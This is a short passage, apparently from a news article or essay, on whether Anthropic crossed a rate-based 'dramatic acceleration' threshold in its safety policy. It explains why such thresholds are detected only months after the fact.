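Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, though this was her own reading. A company can test one model against a fixed level of ability, but it needs several models to establish a rate, so it may cross a threshold defined by a rate months before it can tell. If the faster progress did begin in October 2025, Anthropic's February risk report came about four months into it, and METR's estimate came nine months after that.
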